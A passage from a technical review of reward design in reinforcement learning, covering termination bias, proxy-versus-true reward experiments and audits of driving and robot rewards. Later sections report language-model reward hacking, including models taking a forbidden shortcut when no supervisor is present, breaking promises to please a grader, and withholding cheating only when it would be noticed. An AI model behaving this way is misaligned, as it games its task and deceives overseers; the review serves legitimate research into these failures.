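| PPO, MuJoCo | 5,500.9 | 35.6 | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 |
| PPO, PyBullet | 8,341.4 | 140.5 | 5,976.2 | 6,629.6 |
| SAC, MuJoCo | 8,662.3 | 35.5 | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |
| SAC, PyBullet | 7,458.2 | 139.7 | 9,043.3 | 9,124.6 |

A return of 35.6 corresponds to about four steps on the original reward scale. The standard deviation across the 12 agents was only 0.1, so they all toppled the pendulum almost equally fast. Only the offset differed between the positive and negative conditions, which makes this one of the clearest demonstrations of agents ending episodes early. However, Kobayashi chose the offset to provoke the failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how often designers make the same mistake.

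The correction keeps the estimated value of the state where the episode ended and subtracts a non-negative amount, which shrinks when the estimates suggest that the system has settled. The correction worked for all four sets of agents with negative rewards, though not for every agent in each set. In the PPO and MuJoCo condition, the standard deviation was 4,171.5, so some agents evidently still did badly.

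The correction didn't always help. With PPO and positive rewards in PyBullet, the corrected agents did worse than the standard ones. In MuJoCo's Reacher task, where an arm moves its tip to a target, the PPO agents with negative rewards scored −11.4 with the correction and −8.6 without it. On a sparse-reward task called FingerSpin, they scored 133.5 with it and 158.3 without.

A simpler alternative is to ignore the ending and use the estimated value of the next state as usual. For SAC, this worked nearly as well as the correction and sometimes better. For PPO, it failed on the pendulum whether rewards were positive or negative. Kobayashi therefore suggests switching the correction off for SAC and perhaps strengthening it for PPO.

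The Reacher and FingerSpin results are weaker evidence about quitting because those tasks normally run to a time limit. The simulations treated that limit as a real ending, so the results mostly measure how well each method handles a truncation that the agent didn't cause.

Kostrikov and colleagues described this treatment of endings as a cause of failure in imitation learning five years before Kobayashi, who claims to be the first to point out that it can make learning collapse. Kobayashi showed that it can also make standard algorithms fail with an ordinary, hand-written reward.

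### How a termination rule creates a false optimum

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) maps the problem using a pendulum simple enough that every possible controller can be plotted. The controller applies a torque of θ times the pendulum's angle from upright, so a negative θ pushes the pendulum back up and a positive θ pushes it further over. The cost of each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque.

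With 200-step episodes and no termination rule, average cost is lowest near θ = −0.1, where the controller keeps the pendulum up. It also dips near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the controller saves effort. A learner that starts near this second dip can get stuck there. The equivalent for a simulated humanoid is lying on the ground.

Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115°, from upright. This removed the dip for hanging down, since the pendulum could no longer get there. But it created a new dip at θ = 0.5, where the controller knocks the pendulum over to end the episode.

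In one such episode, computed from their equations, a pendulum released at rest 1 radian from upright passes the limit after 17 steps, at a total cost of about 41. Without the termination rule, the same controller would keep pushing harder and the cost would keep growing. The rule limits the total cost by ending the episode early, so a learner could settle on this terrible controller.

Hämäläinen and colleagues consider three repairs, which work in different ways:

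- An *alive bonus* is a constant reward for every step before the end. With a bonus of 1, the 17-step episode earns 17, while any episode that lasts the full 200 steps earns 200. Even a controller that eventually fails gains by lasting longer, so the learner gets credit for gradual improvement.
- A *termination penalty* applies once, when the rule ends the episode. A penalty of 100 raises the cost of the 17-step episode from 41 to 141 and leaves full-length episodes alone. Without discounting, it gives no credit for falling on step 170 instead of step 17.
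- *Non-negative rewards* replace each squared cost x² with e^(−x²), which always lies between 0 and 1. With one term for the angle and one for the torque, a 17-step episode can earn at most 34, while a pendulum that stays upright with no effort for 200 steps earns 400.

The false optimum disappeared from their plots when they used an alive bonus or non-negative rewards. They recommend combining termination with non-negative rewards by default, because the designer then doesn't have to tune a bonus or penalty. This default suits balancing, where lasting longer is the goal, but for a delivery robot it would favour standing still.

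Another drawback of the recommendation is that optimisation was slower with the exponential rewards than with squared costs in a related test, where the program chose a whole sequence of pushes instead of a controller.

Dropping the termination rule would avoid the new dip but also lose the rule's benefits. In a more complex task with a walking humanoid, Hämäläinen and colleagues found that ending the episode after a fall removed false optima and made the landscape smoother. But these plots map the scores of possible controllers and don't show which ones a learner would find.

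### Alive bonuses in walking robots

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker with three different alive bonuses, using TD3 and ten random seeds for each. The walker earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for effort, unnecessary collisions and pushing its joints to their limits. They left the bonus out of the test scores to compare the agents fairly.

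A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, worked far better than 0 or 5. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step. Falling forward also earns some reward for speed, so the fall isn't purely a case of quitting. But the experiment shows that correcting one bias can cause the other, as the added constant did in the delivery example.

Some agents do better without an alive bonus. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained controllers by making random changes and moving towards the ones that scored well. With the standard alive bonuses, this method found controllers that stood still for a thousand steps. They subtracted the bonus during training and could then train controllers for all six of their locomotion tasks.

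*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* also removed the alive bonus during training, for the MuJoCo versions of Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. TD3 and a modified version of it learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but not when the episode continued. Termination without an alive bonus therefore doesn't always lead agents to end their episodes early. The reward for moving forward was probably larger than the penalty for effort, so these robots' step rewards could become positive without the bonus. The penalties in the walker used by Reda and colleagues may have made this harder for an untrained agent.

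These studies are better evidence about the size of the alive bonus than about termination penalties, which none of them tests separately.

### Newer methods

More recent methods often choose the sign of the rewards, or the value of the final state, according to what ending the episode means in the task. When a robot arm handles objects, for example, the episode often ends in success. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that an imitator with positive rewards may never finish such a task. It describes a correction that makes the rewards always negative by subtracting the largest possible reward at every step. Like a step penalty in a maze, this correction works only if the episode can't end any way except in success.

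*LS-IQ* (2023) instead changes the value assigned to the end of an episode. It builds on IQ-Learn, which learns the value of each action from demonstrations and works out the rewards from those values. IQ-Learn gives the absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends, a value of zero. In one test, this kept its agent from consistently reaching the goal. *LS-IQ* gives the absorbing state the value of a continuing stream of rewards. *RAPID* (2025) does the same for drones that navigate by camera at high speed.

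In other tasks, an early ending means failure. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach goals by learning which later states tend to follow each action. If an action often leads to a crash, fewer later states follow it. The standard method learns only the relative likelihood of the states that do follow, so it overestimates dangerous actions. The paper adjusts both the estimates and the agent's choices to account for the chance of surviving. This improved survival and the rate at which agents reached their goals in navigation and walking tasks.

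*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a broken safety constraint as a partial ending. Each violation multiplies both the current reward and the weight on later rewards by a factor below 1. This would help the agent if its rewards were negative, since a factor of 0.5 turns −1 into −0.5. The algorithm therefore adds an offset to the reward before multiplying. With an offset of 2, the reward of −1 becomes 1, and the violation reduces it to 0.5.

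An ending can affect behaviour even when the reward never changes. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could press an emergency stop while a robot's policy was running. When the researchers fine-tuned the policy with the added reward fixed at zero but marked each stop as a terminal state, the policy learned to avoid interventions at the expense of the task, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore treated each stop as a truncation, so that the learning code still counted the value of the next state. This agent avoided an ending rather than seeking one, but the cause was again the value that the code assigned to the time after the ending.

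Constant bonuses are also still used. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to walk from human motion, includes one to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

### From the simulator to a real robot

In a simulator, a fall does no damage and the next attempt can start immediately. Kobayashi also ran a trial on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. Its reward was negative at every step, and an attempt ended in failure if any motor drew too much current.

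All the agents began to exceed the current limit as they learned to swing harder. Those trained with a terminal value of zero then learned to exceed it as quickly as possible, whereas those trained with Kobayashi's correction kept the current down and learned to swing.

When the learning code ignored endings, the robot kept repeating the same failure. The current wasn't part of its reward, so it had no information about why its attempts were ending. Kobayashi ran only three trials of each method, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the simulations, where ignoring endings had consistently worked well with the same SAC-based algorithm.

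## Experiments that train on a proxy and measure the true objective

The experiments on termination mostly changed the sign of a reward without changing the task. Other experiments test what happens when the reward omits or mismeasures part of the task. Researchers write two reward functions, a proxy and a true objective. They train an agent on the proxy alone, then score it on both.

Researchers who also measure the true return can see it fall while the proxy return rises. A designer who had only the proxy would mistake this for progress. Researchers can also repeat the training with larger networks or more steps to see whether the gap grows. In most of these experiments, the agent games the proxy without ending the episode, so the experiments test an incomplete objective separately from the incentive to stop. But the researchers build in the flaws deliberately, so the results can't show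 how often designers make such mistakes.

### Nine flawed proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out an early systematic study of this kind with four simulators. Their agents drove some of the cars on a busy highway, set social-distancing rules in a pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The nine proxies had three kinds of flaw:

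- *Misweighting*: the proxy covers everything the true objective does but gets the relative importance wrong.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses different measures to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures only part of the relevant area or period. A city that monitors only its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

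For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether behaviour changed suddenly at some size.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
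| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
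| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the fall came with a sudden shift. The fall occurred with one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a general difference.

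The clearest shift happened when the traffic proxy was average speed. With a small network, the self-driving car merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, but with a larger one it stopped and blocked the on-ramp, as in the earlier traffic example. Like the delivery robot that stands still, the car improved its score by not doing its task. Pan and colleagues warn that a designer who extrapolates from smaller networks would not predict such a change.

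Of the nine proxies, the closest to one with a missing completion term is the pandemic proxy without political cost, which Pan and colleagues class as ontological. The delivery robot's proxy doesn't fit misweighting, even as a weight of zero, because misweighting requires the proxy and the true objective to cover the same things, and this proxy doesn't cover deliveries at all. In the pandemic experiment, the larger networks imposed restrictions early, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public might not have accepted it. The pandemic agent acted too soon because its proxy omitted a cost, whereas the robot's proxy omits the benefit of a delivery and leads it to do too little.

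The insulin result depends on whose objective counts as the true one. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. The larger networks did worse by that measure, but a patient who could easily afford insulin might prefer their treatment.

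Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 episodes, using one policy from early in training and one from later. Most correlations were positive, even for some proxies that agents gamed, and they were lower for the later policies. The most strongly correlated pairs showed no gaming, so correlation is informative, but a moderate positive value isn't enough to show that a proxy is safe.

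They also tested a way to catch gaming without measuring the true reward. Each detector compares a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy that people have found acceptable, and flags large differences. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task, so a designer wouldn't know in advance which to trust. A robot that quits is probably easier to catch, because a trusted policy that delivers would rarely quit.

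### A cleaning robot that covers the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a smaller example where one can account for every unit of the gap. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and empty it into the bin, or lay a rug over the dirt.

The proxy is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor. It starts at 20, because the four dirty cells and the bin don't count, and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin. The robot can immediately raise the count without earning any true reward, either by covering dirt with a rug or by picking it up and never taking it to the bin.

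Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The other delivered dirt to the bin and averaged a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. A designer relying on the sensor could therefore barely tell the two policies apart.

Osei then trained two agents with a neural-network version of Q-learning, on the same layout and with 40 steps per episode. The baseline agent learned from the change in the sensor count plus a shaping reward. The repaired agent also received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt and another penalty if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

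| Agent | Proxy reward | True reward (out of 4) | Rugs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty works because covering a cell now earns 1 − 2, or −1, while a delivery still earns 1. Osei also proves an exact identity for every episode:

rise in proxy = true reward + cost

The cost here is the number of units the robot has covered or is still carrying at the end. Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view is either under a rug, in the bin or in the robot, so the number of units that disappear equals the sum of the numbers in those three places.

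We can use the identity to work out what the repaired agent was optimising. Leaving aside discounting and shaping, a penalty of λ per unit of cost gives a total of

proxy rise − λ × cost = true reward + (1 − λ) × cost

With λ = 1, this is the true reward. With Osei's λ = 2, it is the true reward minus the cost. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward in training. However, a designer who can count the cost can calculate the true reward by subtracting it from the proxy reward. The repair therefore requires the designer to know every exploit and be able to detect it. If the robot found a third way to fool the sensor, the penalty wouldn't cover it, and subtracting the cost would no longer give the true reward.

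Osei also derives a guarantee that if the cost could not exceed K, the true reward would always be at least the rise in the proxy minus K. A robot that does nothing satisfies this, because its proxy rise and true reward are both zero, so the guarantee rules out disguised failure but still allows idleness. One suggested way to enforce the limit is to end the episode when the robot reaches it. That is fairly safe here, since the robot incurs no penalty per step and would lose the chance to earn more reward. If each step carried a penalty, the robot could avoid further penalties by reaching the limit.

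For the repaired agent, Osei also recorded 20 episodes of honest cleaning and used them for half of every training batch, because a robot acting at random can easily lay a rug but is unlikely to complete a whole delivery. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards the baseline's, so the penalty evidently wasn't enough by itself. Osei doesn't report an agent that had the demonstrations and no penalty, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The results for trained agents also come from a single layout.

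Some of the reported figures conflict. The baseline's final count of 23 implies a rise of 3, but Osei's check of the identity gives a rise of 2. If 23 is correct, the baseline agent probably used both exploits, covering two units and carrying off a third. If the check is correct, it used only the rug. For the repaired agent, the check gives a cost of 1 with no rugs, so it must have ended the episode with dirt on board, although the paper describes its policy as free of abandonment. The robot's network isn't given the time remaining, which may have made a penalty at the last step hard to learn from. The conflicting figures don't affect the main comparison of 0 deliveries with 2.

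### Language models in grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine small safety tests from 2017 into text so that language models could play them. All nine give the agent an observed reward. Five also have a separate hidden reward that reflects what the designer wanted, and in the other four the two rewards are the same.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without any training on the tasks. In one environment, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut runs through a forbidden cell, and the observed reward includes the penalty for entering it only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In a version of the earlier tomato-watering task, the same model averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one. The paper reports average rewards instead of how often each model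 used an exploit.

It is doubtful that these first results show gaming, because the prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal or the rewards. A model that isn't told about a penalty will naturally take the shortest path. Çağatan and Zhao tested this explanation in Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps but can also collect reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that vague instructions aren't the main cause, because a reasoning version of the model reached 48.4 without being told the goal. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

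An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, the reasoning model scored 41.3, close to the maximum. In its written reasoning, it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect.

The training experiments are better evidence, because the reward shaped what the models learned. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the environments. They used GRPO, which has the model make several attempts from the same starting position and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives approximate results for the two larger models where the rewards differ.

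| Environment | Parameters | Observed, before → after | Hidden, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

One of the three 7-billion-parameter runs in Absent Supervisor stalled and isn't included, and the 14-billion-parameter runs in both environments stopped before training had finished. The paper emphasises the gap that training opened between the two rewards, but training also raised the hidden reward in every row. The models finished better at the intended task than they started, though still far below what was possible.

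In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut is the best policy under the observed reward when no supervisor is present. In Boat Race, however, completing laps earned slightly more observed reward than the exploit. The reasoning model that completed laps earned 24, while the trained models earned 22 by going back and forth. The trained models never tried a full lap, so they had no higher-reward behaviour to learn from.

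### Quitting by walking into the water

Island Navigation comes closest to the delivery robot's failure. The agent loses 1 point per step and should walk to a goal without entering the surrounding water. The episode ends when the agent either reaches the goal or enters the water. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water.

Çağatan and Zhao think that the models wrongly treated water as the goal and that GRPO then reinforced the error. Suppose a model wanders for the full 50 steps in two of four attempts and reaches water after 3 and 5 steps in the other two. The returns are −50, −50, −3 and −5, which average −27. Both short attempts score above that average, so GRPO reinforces them.

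This is a learning trap, because an agent that reaches the goal scores about 45. The four larger models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training all averaged between 43 and 46. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model also learned to reach the goal, but the others did not reach it reliably.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to get the models out of such traps:

- They replaced GRPO with a method that gives credit for individual steps. It changed nothing in Island Navigation or Absent Supervisor.
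- They prompted the model to explore. In Absent Supervisor, this only delayed the point at which it settled on the shortcut.
- They let the model see its last ten steps instead of two, which also failed in Absent Supervisor.
- They rewarded more random choices of words. A small reward had no useful effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Random wording explores a grid poorly, because reaching a distant goal takes many consistent moves. The exploration bonuses that helped agents on the invisible path rewarded unfamiliar states instead. None of the four attempts changed the task reward, so they don't test whether a penalty for entering the water would have worked. In Absent Supervisor, more exploration could hardly have helped when the supervisor was away, because the shortcut was already optimal.

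### Does a stronger optimiser game more?

Pan and colleagues found that larger networks lowered the true reward for five of nine proxies, which suggests that stronger agents can do worse on the true objective. They also strengthened agents in three other ways. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. More precise control of the cars left the traffic proxy roughly unchanged but reduced the true reward. More frequent testing for infection, which gave the pandemic agent better information, also slightly reduced the true reward. They class the Riverraid proxy as harmless because larger networks didn't lower the true reward, so the count of five depends partly on how we measure strength.

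Their other Riverraid proxy gave the opposite result. It rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game continued, which let them survive without playing.

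The grid-world results are also mixed. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward after training was near zero for the two smallest models, about 10 for the next and about 25 for the largest. The gap between observed and hidden reward was about 15 points for the two larger models. In Boat Race, increasing the model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no difference, and in Island Navigation only the largest model ever escaped the trap.

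Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish wrong optima from learning traps, as in the delivery example. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find a wrong optimum, such as stopping the car on the ramp, but it is also more likely to escape a trap like the one in Island Navigation.

A learner also has to be able to find an exploit before it can learn to use it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them. But in *Investigating reward hacking*, a study of coding tasks by the research group EleutherAI, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers had found another model family much worse at finding exploits even when prompted.

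A finished model's general ability doesn't determine how often it games its task, either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from leading developers on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. The models exploited these shortcuts at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Because the models differ in both training and ability, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

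More training may also make a model pursue the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking and measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained some copies of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and other copies on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave the copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time after the task-completion documents and 9% after the honesty documents. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*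 (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like this more common.

Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to gaming. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on its unit tests but holds back because a grader would probably notice. The increase in reward-seeking during training may also not occur in other models. The o3 versions came from a single training run without safety training, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, which might explain the difference between o3 and Olmo, but nobody has shown that it does.

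## Audits and case reports from driving, robotics and games

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how often real designers write flawed reward functions. They collected published reward functions for cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning and worked out which behaviour scores highest under each.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications, including every relevant one that could be found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. It then works out the full reward function for ten of them, chosen arbitrarily, mostly through correspondence with the researchers who wrote them. The sample is small, but designs were not chosen because something had gone wrong with them.

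Thirteen of the 19 contained shaping rewards, such as rewards for overtaking or staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied ten closely, including eight of these thirteen. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. One penalised every lane change, even if it would take the car further from an erratic pedestrian.

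### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

Knox and colleagues compared three imaginary car trips. In the first, the car stays parked. In the second, it drives well but crashes halfway, and in the third it arrives safely. Nearly everyone would rank arriving first and crashing last, so a sound reward function should do the same. The researchers added up the undiscounted rewards for each trip under nine of the ten reward designs, leaving out the tenth because it had no collisions.

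Seven of the nine designs scored the crash higher than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table shows five of the nine.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
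| Town driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |

The audit's appendix lists −515.71 for the crash in the first row, but this figure omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The formula gives −2,342, and the audit's reported result follows only from that value.

A trip that ends in a crash usually scores higher because the car earns reward for progress before it crashes. The CARLA design, named after a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. Half a trip therefore earns about 500 points, and the crash itself subtracts almost nothing. But the crash ends the episode, so the car loses the 500 points it could have earned on the second half.

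This is a different fault from the delivery robot's. A car that scores well by driving until it crashes has a reason to set off, whereas the robot has a reason to end the episode at once. The audit didn't test for quitting, but its appendix gives enough information to check. Under all nine designs, ending the episode immediately scores lower than arriving, either because the car gives up a large positive reward or because the collision penalty exceeds anything it could save by quitting.

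A car that can't yet drive well may get more reward by ending the episode early. The design in the last row comes from *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving*. Each second, the car loses 1 point for every metre per second its speed differs from its target, and gains 7.5 points if no other vehicle is near. A car moving more than 7.5 m/s (about 27 km/h) below its target therefore loses reward every second. It can stop the loss by leaving its lane, which ends the episode with a 1-point penalty.

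The same design also has the opposite bias, because the car sets its own target speed. If it lowers the target from 60 to 30 km/h and keeps to it, the trip takes twice as long and earns about 1,000 points instead of 550. Both incentives follow from the formula, but the audit doesn't report that the trained car acted on either.

### From scores to kilometres per collision

Two designs ranked the three trips correctly. To find out how much risk they tolerated, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

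G_parked = p × G_arrive + (1 − p) × G_crash

They illustrate the method with invented returns of −10 for crashing, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. Solving the equation gives p = 0.25, or one arrival for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, the car covers a third of a kilometre in successful trips per crash, plus half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash, for a total of 0.83 km per collision. A car that drives further than this between collisions scores better than one that stays parked.

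The figures for the two real designs were 1.02 km for driving among pedestrians and 0.11 km for crossing an intersection. By the audit's rough estimate, the stricter design would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

These figures depend on assumptions. For example, Knox and colleagues guessed some route lengths and left out discounting, which nearly all the original projects used in training. But a wrong route length can't explain a gap of 2,000 times. The finding that a crash scored higher than parking in seven designs is also fairly robust, since the difference was hundreds of points in most of them.

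A designer might defend a small collision penalty by arguing that a large one would teach the car never to move, and this problem is serious. Even with a penalty of 10, the indifference point p at the intersection is about 0.83, so a beginner that gets across less than 83% of the time does better by staying parked. The designer would have to raise the penalty to roughly 180,000 to demand even the drunk teenager's level of safety, and driving would then beat parking only for a car that succeeded about 99,999 times in 100,000. This is the learning trap from the delivery example, with parking in place of the exit.

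Knox and colleagues reply that the true objective shouldn't change to suit a learner's current ability. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating the reduced penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

### What the driving papers left out

Whether an agent can score better by quitting depends on what ends an episode and what happens to the score when it ends. Only one of the ten papers, *CIRL*, fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to get at least some of these details from the researchers. According to the appendix, the list of termination conditions came at least partly from correspondence in two cases. Knox and colleagues also rarely found out whether the learning code treated a time limit as a real ending.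 Readers of most of these papers therefore couldn't have checked for termination bias.

The audit found no spectacular loopholes, such as cars that drove in circles for points. Knox and colleagues think this may be because designers had already removed them. Researchers on eight of the projects described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, training a car, watching what it did and adjusting the reward until the behaviour looked acceptable. They would probably have changed a first draft that made the car end the drive early, so such drafts are likely to be more common than the published designs suggest.

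Tuning of this kind fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. The final run is often longer than the trial runs, so the agent could find a flaw in the reward after the designer has stopped looking for one.

### Termination as a punishment for robots

In the CARLA design, losing the rest of the trip was almost the only thing that deterred a crash. Researchers who train simulated robots often use termination as a deterrent on purpose.

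In *DeepMimic*, a character gets no further reward after a fall, which works as a punishment because no step can earn a negative reward. The imitation reward is a weighted sum of four terms, for pose, joint velocity, the position of the hands and feet, and the body's centre of mass. Each term is an exponential that equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows, and the weights add up to 1. For repeated motions such as walking, an episode lasts up to 20 seconds, or 600 steps, so a character that falls after two seconds collects at most 60 points out of a possible 600.

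Ending the episode also improves the training data. Without the rule, the early data would mostly show characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on states that don't help it learn the motion.

Positive step rewards can lead an agent to delay finishing, but *DeepMimic* avoids this in its target-striking task. Before the strike, each step earns less than 1, depending on how close the character's hand or foot is to the target. After the strike, every remaining step earns 1, so striking earlier earns more total reward. The delivery robot's designer could similarly keep the episode running after a delivery and pay the highest step reward until time runs out.

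Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", turned termination into a graded punishment. They trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on things like joint torque and the force of its footsteps. Breaking a limit doesn't stop the simulation. Instead, the learning code multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of termination:

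δ = largest value, over all limits, of p_max × (size of violation ÷ largest recent violation)

p_max is 1 for limits that the robot must never break, such as the ban on hitting its knees against something. For other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Suppose a robot's expected reward is 100 points and it exceeds a torque limit by 40% of the largest recent violation, with p_max at 0.25. Then δ is 0.1, and the expected reward falls by 10 points.

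As with the partial endings described earlier, scaling down a reward punishes the robot only if the reward is positive. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that no reward is negative. They say this loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower limit, since a designer can add a constant to all of them. The size of that constant still matters, because it changes how much the robot gains from staying within its limits compared with doing its task well.

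Even with non-negative rewards, a termination rule can be too strict. In simulation on flat ground, a robot trained with a graded termination rule earned an average of 682.9 points and broke a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A rival method, N-P3O, earned 593.2 and broke a limit 8% of the time. The method from *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, which cuts off all future reward at the first violation, earned nothing. An untrained robot with dozens of limits to respect presumably broke one almost immediately, so it never received enough reward to learn from. These averages cover only four training runs per method, but chance is unlikely to explain a score of zero. The graded rule also worked on a real robot, which climbed stairs and a high platform.

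### Clipping negative rewards

Designers of walking robots often want to penalize effort and jerky movement as well as reward the robot for following commands. To keep the penalties from making a fall worthwhile, they can add an alive bonus or replace any negative step reward with zero.

LeggedGym-Ex, a software library derived from the earlier legged_gym, has an option that raises a step's total reward to zero if it is negative. According to the library's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the code does this after adding up all the weighted rewards and penalties for the step. The option is on by default in *legged_robot_config.py*, without a stated reason. When it is on, no step can score below zero, so the robot has no negative scores to avoid by falling and ending the episode early.

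Clipping negative rewards to zero doesn't require the designer to tune a size, as an alive bonus does, but it discards information. Steps worth −0.1 and −5 both become zero, so a robot gains nothing from an improvement that still leaves its reward negative. Clipping also limits how much a robot can lose from a single violent movement. Suppose a smooth gait earns 1 point on each of two steps, while a violent one earns 3 and then loses 5. The smooth gait totals 2 and the violent one −2, but after clipping the violent gait totals 3 and scores higher.

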